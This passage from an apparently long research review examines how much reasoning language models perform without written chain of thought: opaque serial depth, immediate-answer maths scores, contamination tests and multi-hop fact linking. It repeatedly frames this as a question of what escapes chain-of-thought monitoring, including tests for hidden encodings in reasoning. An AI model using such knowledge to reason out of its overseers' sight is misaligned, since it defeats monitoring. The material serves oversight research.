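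For the cups, filler can let the network combine different parts of the series at the same time. The network still needs successive rounds, because the final rearrangement depends on combinations it has to work out first. If TC0 and NC1 differ, any fixed number of layers becomes too few once the series is long enough, even with a polynomial amount of filler. London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision, padded transformers with any given number of layers can solve more problems if they are given enough additional layers.

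The theorems also involve far more filler than experiments use. For an input of 100 tokens, n³ filler tokens would be a million, while experiments add several hundred at most. The theorems therefore do not predict how much a short row of dots will help an existing model.

### Opaque serial depth

Circuit classes describe how problems scale, but they don't give a figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed one, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through something a person can read. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network between readable points. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit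 they can construct.

In this method, each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding m numbers takes log₂ m steps, rounded up. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one for multiplication and one for the activation function. The second takes four steps, because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

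For a transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens, the depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Their bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. Most of the operations counted are additions inside matrix multiplications, so Gemma 3 1B can take far fewer than 4,490 reasoning steps.

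Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and capped the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules, Redwood Research calculated a bound of only 1,954 for the same Gemma model: 22 layers with a limited attention window at 73 steps each, four layers with full attention at 79, and 32 steps to choose the output token. The two methods give such different results that figures are comparable only within one method. Redwood's approximation for a standard transformer is

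depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For an 80-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a 1,000-token prompt, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 6,320 steps. Adding 1,000 dots to the prompt doubles the number of positions but raises the total by only about 1%, to 6,400. The extra 80 steps come from adding up contributions from more positions. The dots do not otherwise allow a longer chain of steps, because every move from one position to another uses a layer. A path can therefore pass through at most about 80 of the 1,000 dots.

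If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead, each token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The path from question to answer may then run through 1,000 forward passes and more than six million operations. The opaque depth is still about 6,400 operations, because each written token is readable and so ends one opaque path and starts another.

The depth depends on which tokens count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model originally learned to produce them by imitating human text or other material people can understand. Their definition excludes new outputs that developers add without such meanings, and tokens that developers train the model to use as a code for another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a token, even if the resulting chain of thought becomes unintelligible. Researchers can therefore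 calculate the depth before training, but a low depth does not guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

Opaque depth mainly separates current models from designs that reason without text. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final activations back into its first layer, so 1,000 such steps multiply the opaque depth by 1,000. A reader could infer very little from an empty reasoning block about how long such a model had been computing. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with an opaque depth above 17,000. Less information is available about closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

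Depth can also be a misleading measure of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and 12,200 steps of its calculated depth come from a repeated normalisation procedure that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research treats this as a flaw in the definition of depth, since such a procedure could not do sophisticated reasoning.

### How far the theory applies to real models

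The circuit theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while real models have a fixed maximum length and often dozens of layers. London and Kanade cite a proof that transformers can simulate any finite automaton if their number of layers grows with log n. The five-cup problem is therefore less of an obstacle for real models than the theorems might suggest. If each round of combining took three layers, a 60-layer model could do 20 rounds, enough in principle for about a million swaps.

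Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeat. If each repetition took three layers, 60 layers would allow only 20 repetitions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and on combining permutations, especially for models with few layers, as the theory predicts.

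Most questions in tests of immediate answers require much shorter chains of steps. The tungsten question needs two lookups, which can happen in parallel, and one addition. No theorem here rules out a network of 60 or more layers doing that computation, or even several dependent lookups, before its first answer token. The theory supports the claim that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through text, but it doesn't show that a correct answer to an ordinary question must have come from memory.

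The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them, so a model may not learn everything its layers could compute. In London and Kanade's own small test, two-layer models learned to tell odd from even with filler only when training also supplied the intermediate counts.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, studied how training might close this gap. In their task, the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the model is not told which k. For k = 16, four layers are enough to multiply the relevant values in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. But earlier work had proved that standard gradient-based training on questions and answers alone makes almost no progress without an impractically large number of examples or updates.

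In a test with n = 30 and k = 16, Huang and colleagues first trained the model with all the intermediate products visible. They then hid the eight products of the first round, the four of the second, and finally the two of the third, which left only the answer to predict. The error jumped each time they hid a round, then fell back to nearly zero. By the end, the four-layer model was 100% accurate in a single forward pass. Its attention patterns matched the intended method, with each position attending to the two values it had to multiply. The theorem states that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task by hiding the products gradually, from a polynomial number of examples.

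However, Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer handled which round, restricted attention to match, and built in the function that multiplies two values, so the model had to learn only which values to combine. The blanked positions also stayed in the input as working space, much like filler. The result shows that written steps during training can make an unwritten computation learnable, but it is weak evidence that ordinary language models learn such computations on their own.

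*Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a related experiment in which four-layer transformers simulated various automata for 15, 20 or 25 steps. Training on the answers alone failed. When the researchers instead trained the models with the steps written out and gradually removed them, starting with the first, some training runs reached more than 95% accuracy on new sequences, while the rest stayed near chance. The possible sequences far outnumbered the training examples, so the successful models could not have memorised the answers. Even a one-layer model sometimes succeeded. A network can therefore simulate more steps than it has layers, and it doesn't have to represent every intermediate result that a person would write down.

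## Are correct immediate answers to maths problems computed or remembered?

Models compute some correct immediate answers and remember others. If researchers generate a new arithmetic problem, a correct immediate answer is almost certainly computed, because the problem does not appear in the training data. The strongest models have evidently memorised many of the answers to well-known competition benchmarks. For less familiar competition problems, most of the evidence favours computation.

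### Two sets of problems

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reports immediate-answer scores for 21 language models on two sets of problems. One set contains 907 competition questions, most of them easy. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle schools, about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from the latest Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Many of the MATHCOUNTS questions need only basic algebra followed by some arithmetic. The other set contains 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

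Greenblatt instructed the models to reply with only the number. Each problem came after ten others from the same set, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation in which the replies contained only the answers. For Anthropic's Claude models, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so the next token had to begin the answer. The other models did not allow this, so their prompts ended with "Answer:" instead, which is a weaker safeguard against the model writing out steps first.

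The table gives accuracy for some of the models without filler tokens or problem repeats. Adding filler tokens or repeats raised several of these scores. All the scores date from December 2025.

| Model | Competition problems | Generated arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% |
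| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 are too close to rank on the competition problems, because a score near 45% on 907 problems has a margin of error of about three points. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 did much better on those problems than on the arithmetic, while the two Opus models did slightly worse. Either remembered competition answers or weak arithmetic could explain this pattern, since a competition problem may need fewer or easier calculations than a seven-operation expression.

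Guessing explains very little, because the model has to produce an exact number and has no answer choices to pick from. But some expressions are easier than they look. If the last operation divides a small number by a larger one and rounds down, the result is always 0 or −1, so the model needs only a rough idea of the numbers' sizes. Cases like this may account for some of GPT-3.5's 6.7%.

### Five steps in a row

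One of the generated expressions is

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))

The asterisk means multiplication, and the double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. As written, five of the six operations form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 × 23 | −805 |
| 2 | −805 ÷ 30, rounded down | −27 |
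| 3 | −27 × −68 | 1,836 |
| 4 | −65 − 1,836 | −1,901 |
| 5 | 133 − (−1,901) | 2,034 |

The 133 in step 5 comes from the sixth operation, 77 − (−56), which the network can do at any point before that step. It could also shorten the chain by one step by adding 133 and 65 during the multiplications, then adding the total, 198, to 1,836. Step 2 is easy to get wrong because the exact quotient, about −26.8, must be rounded down to −27. A model that dropped the decimals instead would get −26 and finish with 1,966.

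A model is very unlikely to have memorised 2,034 as the answer to this expression. There are 199⁷ ways to choose the seven numbers, about 12 quadrillion, before counting the choices of operations and brackets. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, put the training data of Alibaba's Qwen models at up to 36 trillion tokens. Even if every token were a whole expression of this kind, which is impossible, the data would cover only about 0.3% of the choices. Opus 4.5 answered 46.8% of the test expressions correctly.

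The model may still have memorised parts of the calculation. There are fewer than 40,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers between −99 and 99, so it could have learned all the products needed in steps 1 and 3 like a multiplication table. It would still have to carry the result of one step into the next. Using remembered facts in this way counts as latent computation, as does recalling tungsten's atomic number and adding to it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network follows the five steps in this order. Finding out would require measuring its activations.

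### Difficulty as a test for memory

Greenblatt assembled new competition problems because the usual ones were no longer a fair test. Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right answer 80% to 90% of the time on the MATH benchmark and on past problems from the AMC and the harder AIME, two American school competitions. Its success was also unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which Opus 4.5 itself had rated on a scale from 1 (basic arithmetic) to 10 (harder than any AIME problem).

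A model that relies on memory should do about equally well on easy and hard problems, because recalling a stored answer takes no more work for a twenty-step problem than for a two-step one. If the model computes the answer, each extra step adds a chance of error, and a long enough problem needs more layers than the network has. For example, if each step succeeded 90% of the time, the model would solve 81% of two-step problems but only 35% of ten-step ones. A drop in accuracy as problems get harder therefore suggests computation, while no drop suggests contamination, meaning that the model saw the answers in training.

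The overall scores also suggest that the answers are remembered. AIME problems are much harder than most of the 907 that Greenblatt collected, yet Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on the familiar benchmarks as on the new set. It would be very odd for a model that computes its answers to do better on harder problems.

Generated arithmetic shows how immediate accuracy changes with the number of operations when whole answers cannot come from memory. In *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, which appeared by April 2026, immediate accuracy fell to 50% at about 5.2 operations for Opus 4.5, 3.8 for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4, and 3.1 for GPT-4.1. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 stayed at 99% or more up to ten operations. These thresholds fit well with Greenblatt's arithmetic scores, where GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 also nearly tied, at 25.0% and 28.3%.

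On the 907 competition problems, the accuracy of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 also fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Greenblatt found this within each of the three sources, and saw no large differences between sources at the same difficulty. The HMMT problems came out after the models' training data ended, so if memory had helped a lot on the older problems, accuracy should have been noticeably lower on equally difficult HMMT problems. However, 40 HMMT problems are too few to reveal a modest effect.

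A falling curve does not rule out memory, however. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the answers at every level of difficulty, and computes the rest with accuracy c. Its total accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × c.

Suppose a model's accuracy on problems it hasn't memorised falls from 90% on the easiest to 10% on the hardest. If it has memorised 80% of the answers at every difficulty, its overall accuracy falls only from 98% to 82%, which could look almost flat in a small sample. If it has memorised 20%, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 28%, which is not very different from a model that has memorised nothing. Checking whether accuracy falls with difficulty is therefore a good way to detect heavy contamination but a poor way to detect light contamination.

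Memory alone could produce a falling curve if easy problems appear more often in the training data than hard ones. The ratings may also be skewed, because a model might judge a problem easier if it has seen that problem before. Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the 907 problems are in the training data, but usually without their answers nearby, and that a smaller number appear in the same document as their answers.

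It is even harder to rule out that a problem resembles others the model has seen. Greenblatt lists ten randomly chosen problems of middling difficulty, six of which Opus 4.5 answered correctly when the prompt stated each problem five times. One asks for the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. A leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a right-angled triangle with the familiar proportions 3:4:5, which leads to a height of 24 cm, a shorter base of 14 cm and an area of 768 cm². A model that recognises the triangle can skip much of the geometry.

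Another of the six problems is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, the same as for any question about dividing eight things into pairs, so a model could know it without having seen this problem. Changing the number of tentacles would be a weak check of whether the model computes the answer, since the answer for ten, 945, is equally standard. By contrast, Opus 4.5 failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, though there are only eight. Two problems with similar difficulty ratings can require very different amounts of computation from a model that knows a pattern for one of them.

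### Can a model finish the question?

A more direct way to detect contamination is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu and colleagues did this in July 2025 with two Qwen models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One MATH-500 question is how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, wrote out a solution and reached the right answer, 7. Llama completed it as a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

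The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two benchmarks at the bottom are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. A model can sometimes guess the end of a question when only a little is missing. Given the first 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B each completed 5% of LiveMathBench. Correct guesses are rare when 40% of the question is missing, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 54.6% of MATH-500, so those questions were almost certainly in its training data.

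The test shows that a model has memorised the questions, but not that it can produce the answers immediately. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, but it could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering. It might have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, or recited a memorised solution line by line. Neither requires a direct link from the question to the final number. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the Qwen3 series, yet Qwen3-32B scored only 33.6% on MATH and GSM8K questions when Lei and colleagues opened the answer box for it, so that it had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on the older benchmarks with no room to recite a solution, so it must have had many of the final answers available without writing one out.

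Contamination may also explain some of the correct immediate answers to MATH-500 problems that Zhu and colleagues obtained from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. Its near misses look more like slightly wrong calculations, since a model that had memorised the answer would be unlikely to be off by one.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, so that no model could have seen the problems before. In the usual chat format, the Qwen2.5 models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, which suggests that they had no stored answers. Such a decline supports latent computation only if the model has to answer immediately, and these models were free to write out their working.

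Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On the arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, whereas correct rewards helped steadily. If the model were so capable at maths that almost any training would bring its ability out, random rewards should have helped on these problems too. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had made the model better at retrieving memorised MATH-500 answers, not better at reasoning.

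### How much written reasoning adds

Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the 907 competition problems when it answered immediately and 90.6% when Greenblatt let it write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning, it solved 97.6% of the problems with a difficulty rating of 3 or lower, so errors in the answer key can't explain most of its immediate failures. Greenblatt still thinks it likely that more than 2% of the recorded answers are wrong.

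This gap indicates that Opus 4.5 had no stored answer it could retrieve directly for at least 400 problems, since it could solve them in writing but not immediately. The gap doesn't show how the model got the other 410 right. It also shows why the choice of benchmark matters, because if a model already answers 80% to 90% of MATH or AIME problems immediately, written reasoning can add at most 10 to 20 points. An experimenter who used only those benchmarks would conclude that the model hardly needs to write anything down.

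Anthropic faced this problem when assessing a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the model's performance on AIME 2025 without a chain of thought as high, even though most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this performance to leaked benchmark questions rather than to a strong ability to reason without leaving any text for people to monitor. AIME 2025 had been a clean test for the Qwen2.5 models, which came out before it, so a benchmark that was once clean can become useless for testing newer models.

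Later models still benefit from written reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at maths with a chain of thought than without one. To test whether the model was using the wording of its reasoning to carry information that readers could not see, Anthropic replaced the text with a paraphrase. The model did just as well on maths problems with the paraphrase, so the benefit came from steps that a person could read.

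## Can models link facts without writing down the link?

Models can link two facts without writing down the link, but far less reliably than they recall either fact alone. Their success depends on which facts the question joins and how they learned them. Accuracy falls steeply when the question requires a third fact.

A multi-hop question requires looking up one fact and using it to look up another. For example, naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition" takes two hops, because you must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question never names. Unlike the two lookups in the tungsten question, these cannot happen in parallel, because the second depends on the first.

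Memorization is also harder to rule out with real facts than with generated arithmetic. A model can only know a real fact if it was in the training data, which may also have contained the combination of the two facts.

### How a model can skip the link

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many web pages mention both Johansson and the United States, so the model could answer correctly from that association alone. It could also ignore Johansson and name the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

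*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard measure for such questions, the compositionality gap, which is how often a model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. However, they had no count of how often the subjects and answers of their questions appeared together in training data, so they could not tell which correct answers came from linking the facts.

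### Looking for each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for signs of the two hops inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then repeated the measurement with "Thriller", which has a different singer. If the model were not working out who the phrase refers to, the log probability should be higher with the original song only about half the time. At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

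The second hop was harder to measure. Yang and colleagues compared the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt with its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score for the two predictions is

−½ H(p, q) − ½ H(q, p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token after the two prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when one set of probabilities predicts the other well. A higher score therefore means more similar predictions. They then nudged the activation x at one layer in the direction that most increases R, the score for "Stevie Wonder" from the first test:

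x + α∇R(x).

If the model uses the bridge entity, a small nudge of this kind should make its prediction more like the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. At the best layer, this happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The largest model was better than the smallest at identifying the bridge entity, but no better at using it.

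Both signs appeared together in up to 46% of prompts for the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is an average, and the rate varied widely between types of question. For questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president, it was between 66% and 82% in all three models.

These percentages measure how often small changes went in the expected direction, so they don't show how many questions the models answered correctly by making both hops. Yang and colleagues point out that the percentages could also understate the models' ability, because the team tracked one layer at a time and a model may spread the work over several.

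### Removing the shortcuts

Nine months later, an overlapping team tested directly for correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) first checked the earlier test by Press and colleagues against a public training corpus. The subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, and for all of the questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

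Their own dataset, SOCRATES, contains 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appear together in a collection of 4.8 billion public documents. The collection stands in for the models' actual training data, which most developers keep secret. To catch guessing, the researchers also asked each question with the subject removed, as in "In the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they dropped the question for that model. They also discarded replies that included the bridge entity, such as "1984, United States".

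They then calculated latent composability, the percentage of the remaining two-hop questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both single facts. These were the results for the best two of the 41 models.

| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the linking fact is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. With a different mix of questions, the same models could have scored almost anywhere between 6% and 85%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall with a chain of thought, so it could combine the facts once it had written the year down.

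Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the bridge entity is a country because training texts often present facts about a country together or already combined. They also examined Mistral 7B with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a blank slot in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. The continuation may then describe what the activation represents. The bridge entity appeared in these continuations more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which supports the view that the model was resolving the link in the country questions instead of skipping it.

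Average scores were about three times as high on a dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no filters against shortcuts.

One smaller experiment did not need a stand-in collection. The developers of OLMo 7B published its training data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the subject and answer of a question had never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 questions, the model recalled both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it learned the single facts before the combination. The 12% success rate is poor, but these successes are unlikely to come from an association between subject and answer.

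### Facts that nobody had written before

Inventing the facts more reliably keeps their combination out of the training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, wrote 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer.

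For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without reasoning, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the single facts. The test used two-hop questions about those 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other answers, so there was no sign of partial success. The revised version of the paper, originally titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, gives a more mixed picture because the result depended on where the facts came from.

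| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers to two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | At chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from ordinary pretraining | Often correct |

For the last row, the researchers might fine-tune a model on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then ask who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model had already learned who created Python, but Kevin existed only in the fine-tuning data, so it could not have stored an answer about him. This is strong evidence that models can combine two facts without writing down the bridge entity.

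The failure with two invented facts is weaker evidence of a general limit. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can make a model look less capable than it is, just as shortcuts can make it look more capable. Models see well-known facts in many contexts during pretraining, but the invented facts appeared only in short questions and answers built from templates.

### Two, three and four hops

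*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested newer models and returned to natural facts, but combined them in ways unlikely to appear in print. Each question starts with a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. That number then determines an element, the winner of an award in a particular year, or the US state that joined the union in that position. Three-hop questions add another lookup. One asks for the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining the union matches selenium's atomic number. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera".

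Every template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The same holds for the intermediate values, so a model could not easily guess one and continue from there. Greenblatt also tried to avoid links that barely count as a hop. For example, a model may treat "17th US president" almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, because many texts put the two side by side.

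A similar problem may have inflated the country scores in SOCRATES. Of its 166 country questions, 138 begin with a university, and a model may connect a university's name with its country so strongly that the first hop requires little computation. Birth years are less closely tied to names.

These are the results without filler tokens or problem repeats, both of which raise them.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
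|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance, even with filler tokens or repeats. Opus 4's 5% on three-hop questions is also about what guessing could achieve. Missing knowledge explains very little of this, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

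Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 at linking facts in an immediate answer, although it did better on competition maths answered the same way. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% with filler tokens, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

The Gemini scores are less certain because the model's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's response for it, gave it 20 solved examples, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model may still have reasoned sometimes, with the service that relayed its responses leaving the reasoning out. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have helped there too. Greenblatt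 also limited responses to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference.

### Leo Gao's two questions

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. To make the prediction testable, Gao posted two questions on the forecasting site Manifold and asked whether a model could answer them immediately by 2026.

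The easier question, which has the same structure as the tungsten question, is what uranium's atomic number plus the mathematician Euler's age at death equals. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini answered correctly 20% of the time without filler tokens and 80% with them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly in 128 attempts each.

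Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong on both questions. The evidence on the harder question is weaker because it comes from one model, whose reasoning could not be switched off. Both questions had also been public for almost three years, so the answers may have been in the models' training data.

Greenblatt therefore generated several hundred similar questions. On the easier kind, Gemini scored 86.7% without filler tokens, and Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% without examples or repeats. With filler tokens, Gemini scored 89.0% on the easier questions but only 36.0% on the harder ones. A model can easily name an element when given its atomic number, but the task is much harder when the model has to work out the number internally first.

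### When the link comes too late

The order of the layers may explain this. A model stores facts in its weights, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose the facts about Stevie Wonder's family are in layers 20 to 30. If the model identifies him by layer 15, it can still use those facts, but if it identifies him only at layer 40, it has already passed the layers that store them.

Experiments in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) support this account. As *Opening the Black Box* reports, the researchers found that early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the model completed the first hop too late. The researchers then tried "back-patching", in which they copied activations from later layers into earlier ones and ran the remaining layers again. This corrected some wrong answers, so in those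 cases the model had the right bridge entity and the second fact, but identified the entity too late to use the fact.

Greenblatt also found that models can chain more lookups when they don't have to recall the facts from their weights. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It therefore had enough layers for four lookups in a row. Attention can read a table in the prompt at many layers, but a fact in the weights may be available at only a few.

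But storage order cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each invented pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into the layers above, so every pair was in the right order. Immediate answers stayed close to chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so if order were the only problem, ordinary fine-tuning would have given an accuracy of about 50%. Training the model to represent the bridge entity at a middle layer did not help either.

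### Do the hops happen in order?

The clearest example of a model linking facts in sequence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

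Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so this question would fail the SOCRATES filter. Anthropic found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. But an association between Dallas and Austin cannot produce "Sacramento", so the replacement experiment shows that the model was also using the state to find the capital.

Longer chains of facts look less orderly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be read from the activations. They used questions with two to four hops, and only those where the model got both the whole question and each individual fact right. The table gives the averages for Llama 3 8B.

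| Number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject of the question | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears in earlier layers than the answer, as expected if the model resolves the hops in order. On four-hop questions, the final answer appears before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. They think hop-by-hop order is just the most common pattern on short questions.

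Some answers that show up at layer 4 may simply be associations or likely guesses, because Liu and colleagues did not remove questions whose subject and answer appear together in training data. They describe the early signal as similar to intuition and use it to explain shortcuts. The signal's influence also differed between the models. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disturbing the early activations at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing those at its subject, while in Llama 3 it did much less. In GPT-J, the final answer still appeared later than the first bridge entity on average, even with four hops.

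The inversion is good evidence that a model can answer a long question correctly without an orderly chain, but weak evidence against such chains on questions designed to block shortcuts. Repeating the measurement on those questions would help distinguish fast reasoning from association.

### Do models have to see facts combined in training?

In June 2026, Karmim, Martí and colleagues argued in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that a model can link facts only for entities that appeared in combined facts during its pretraining.

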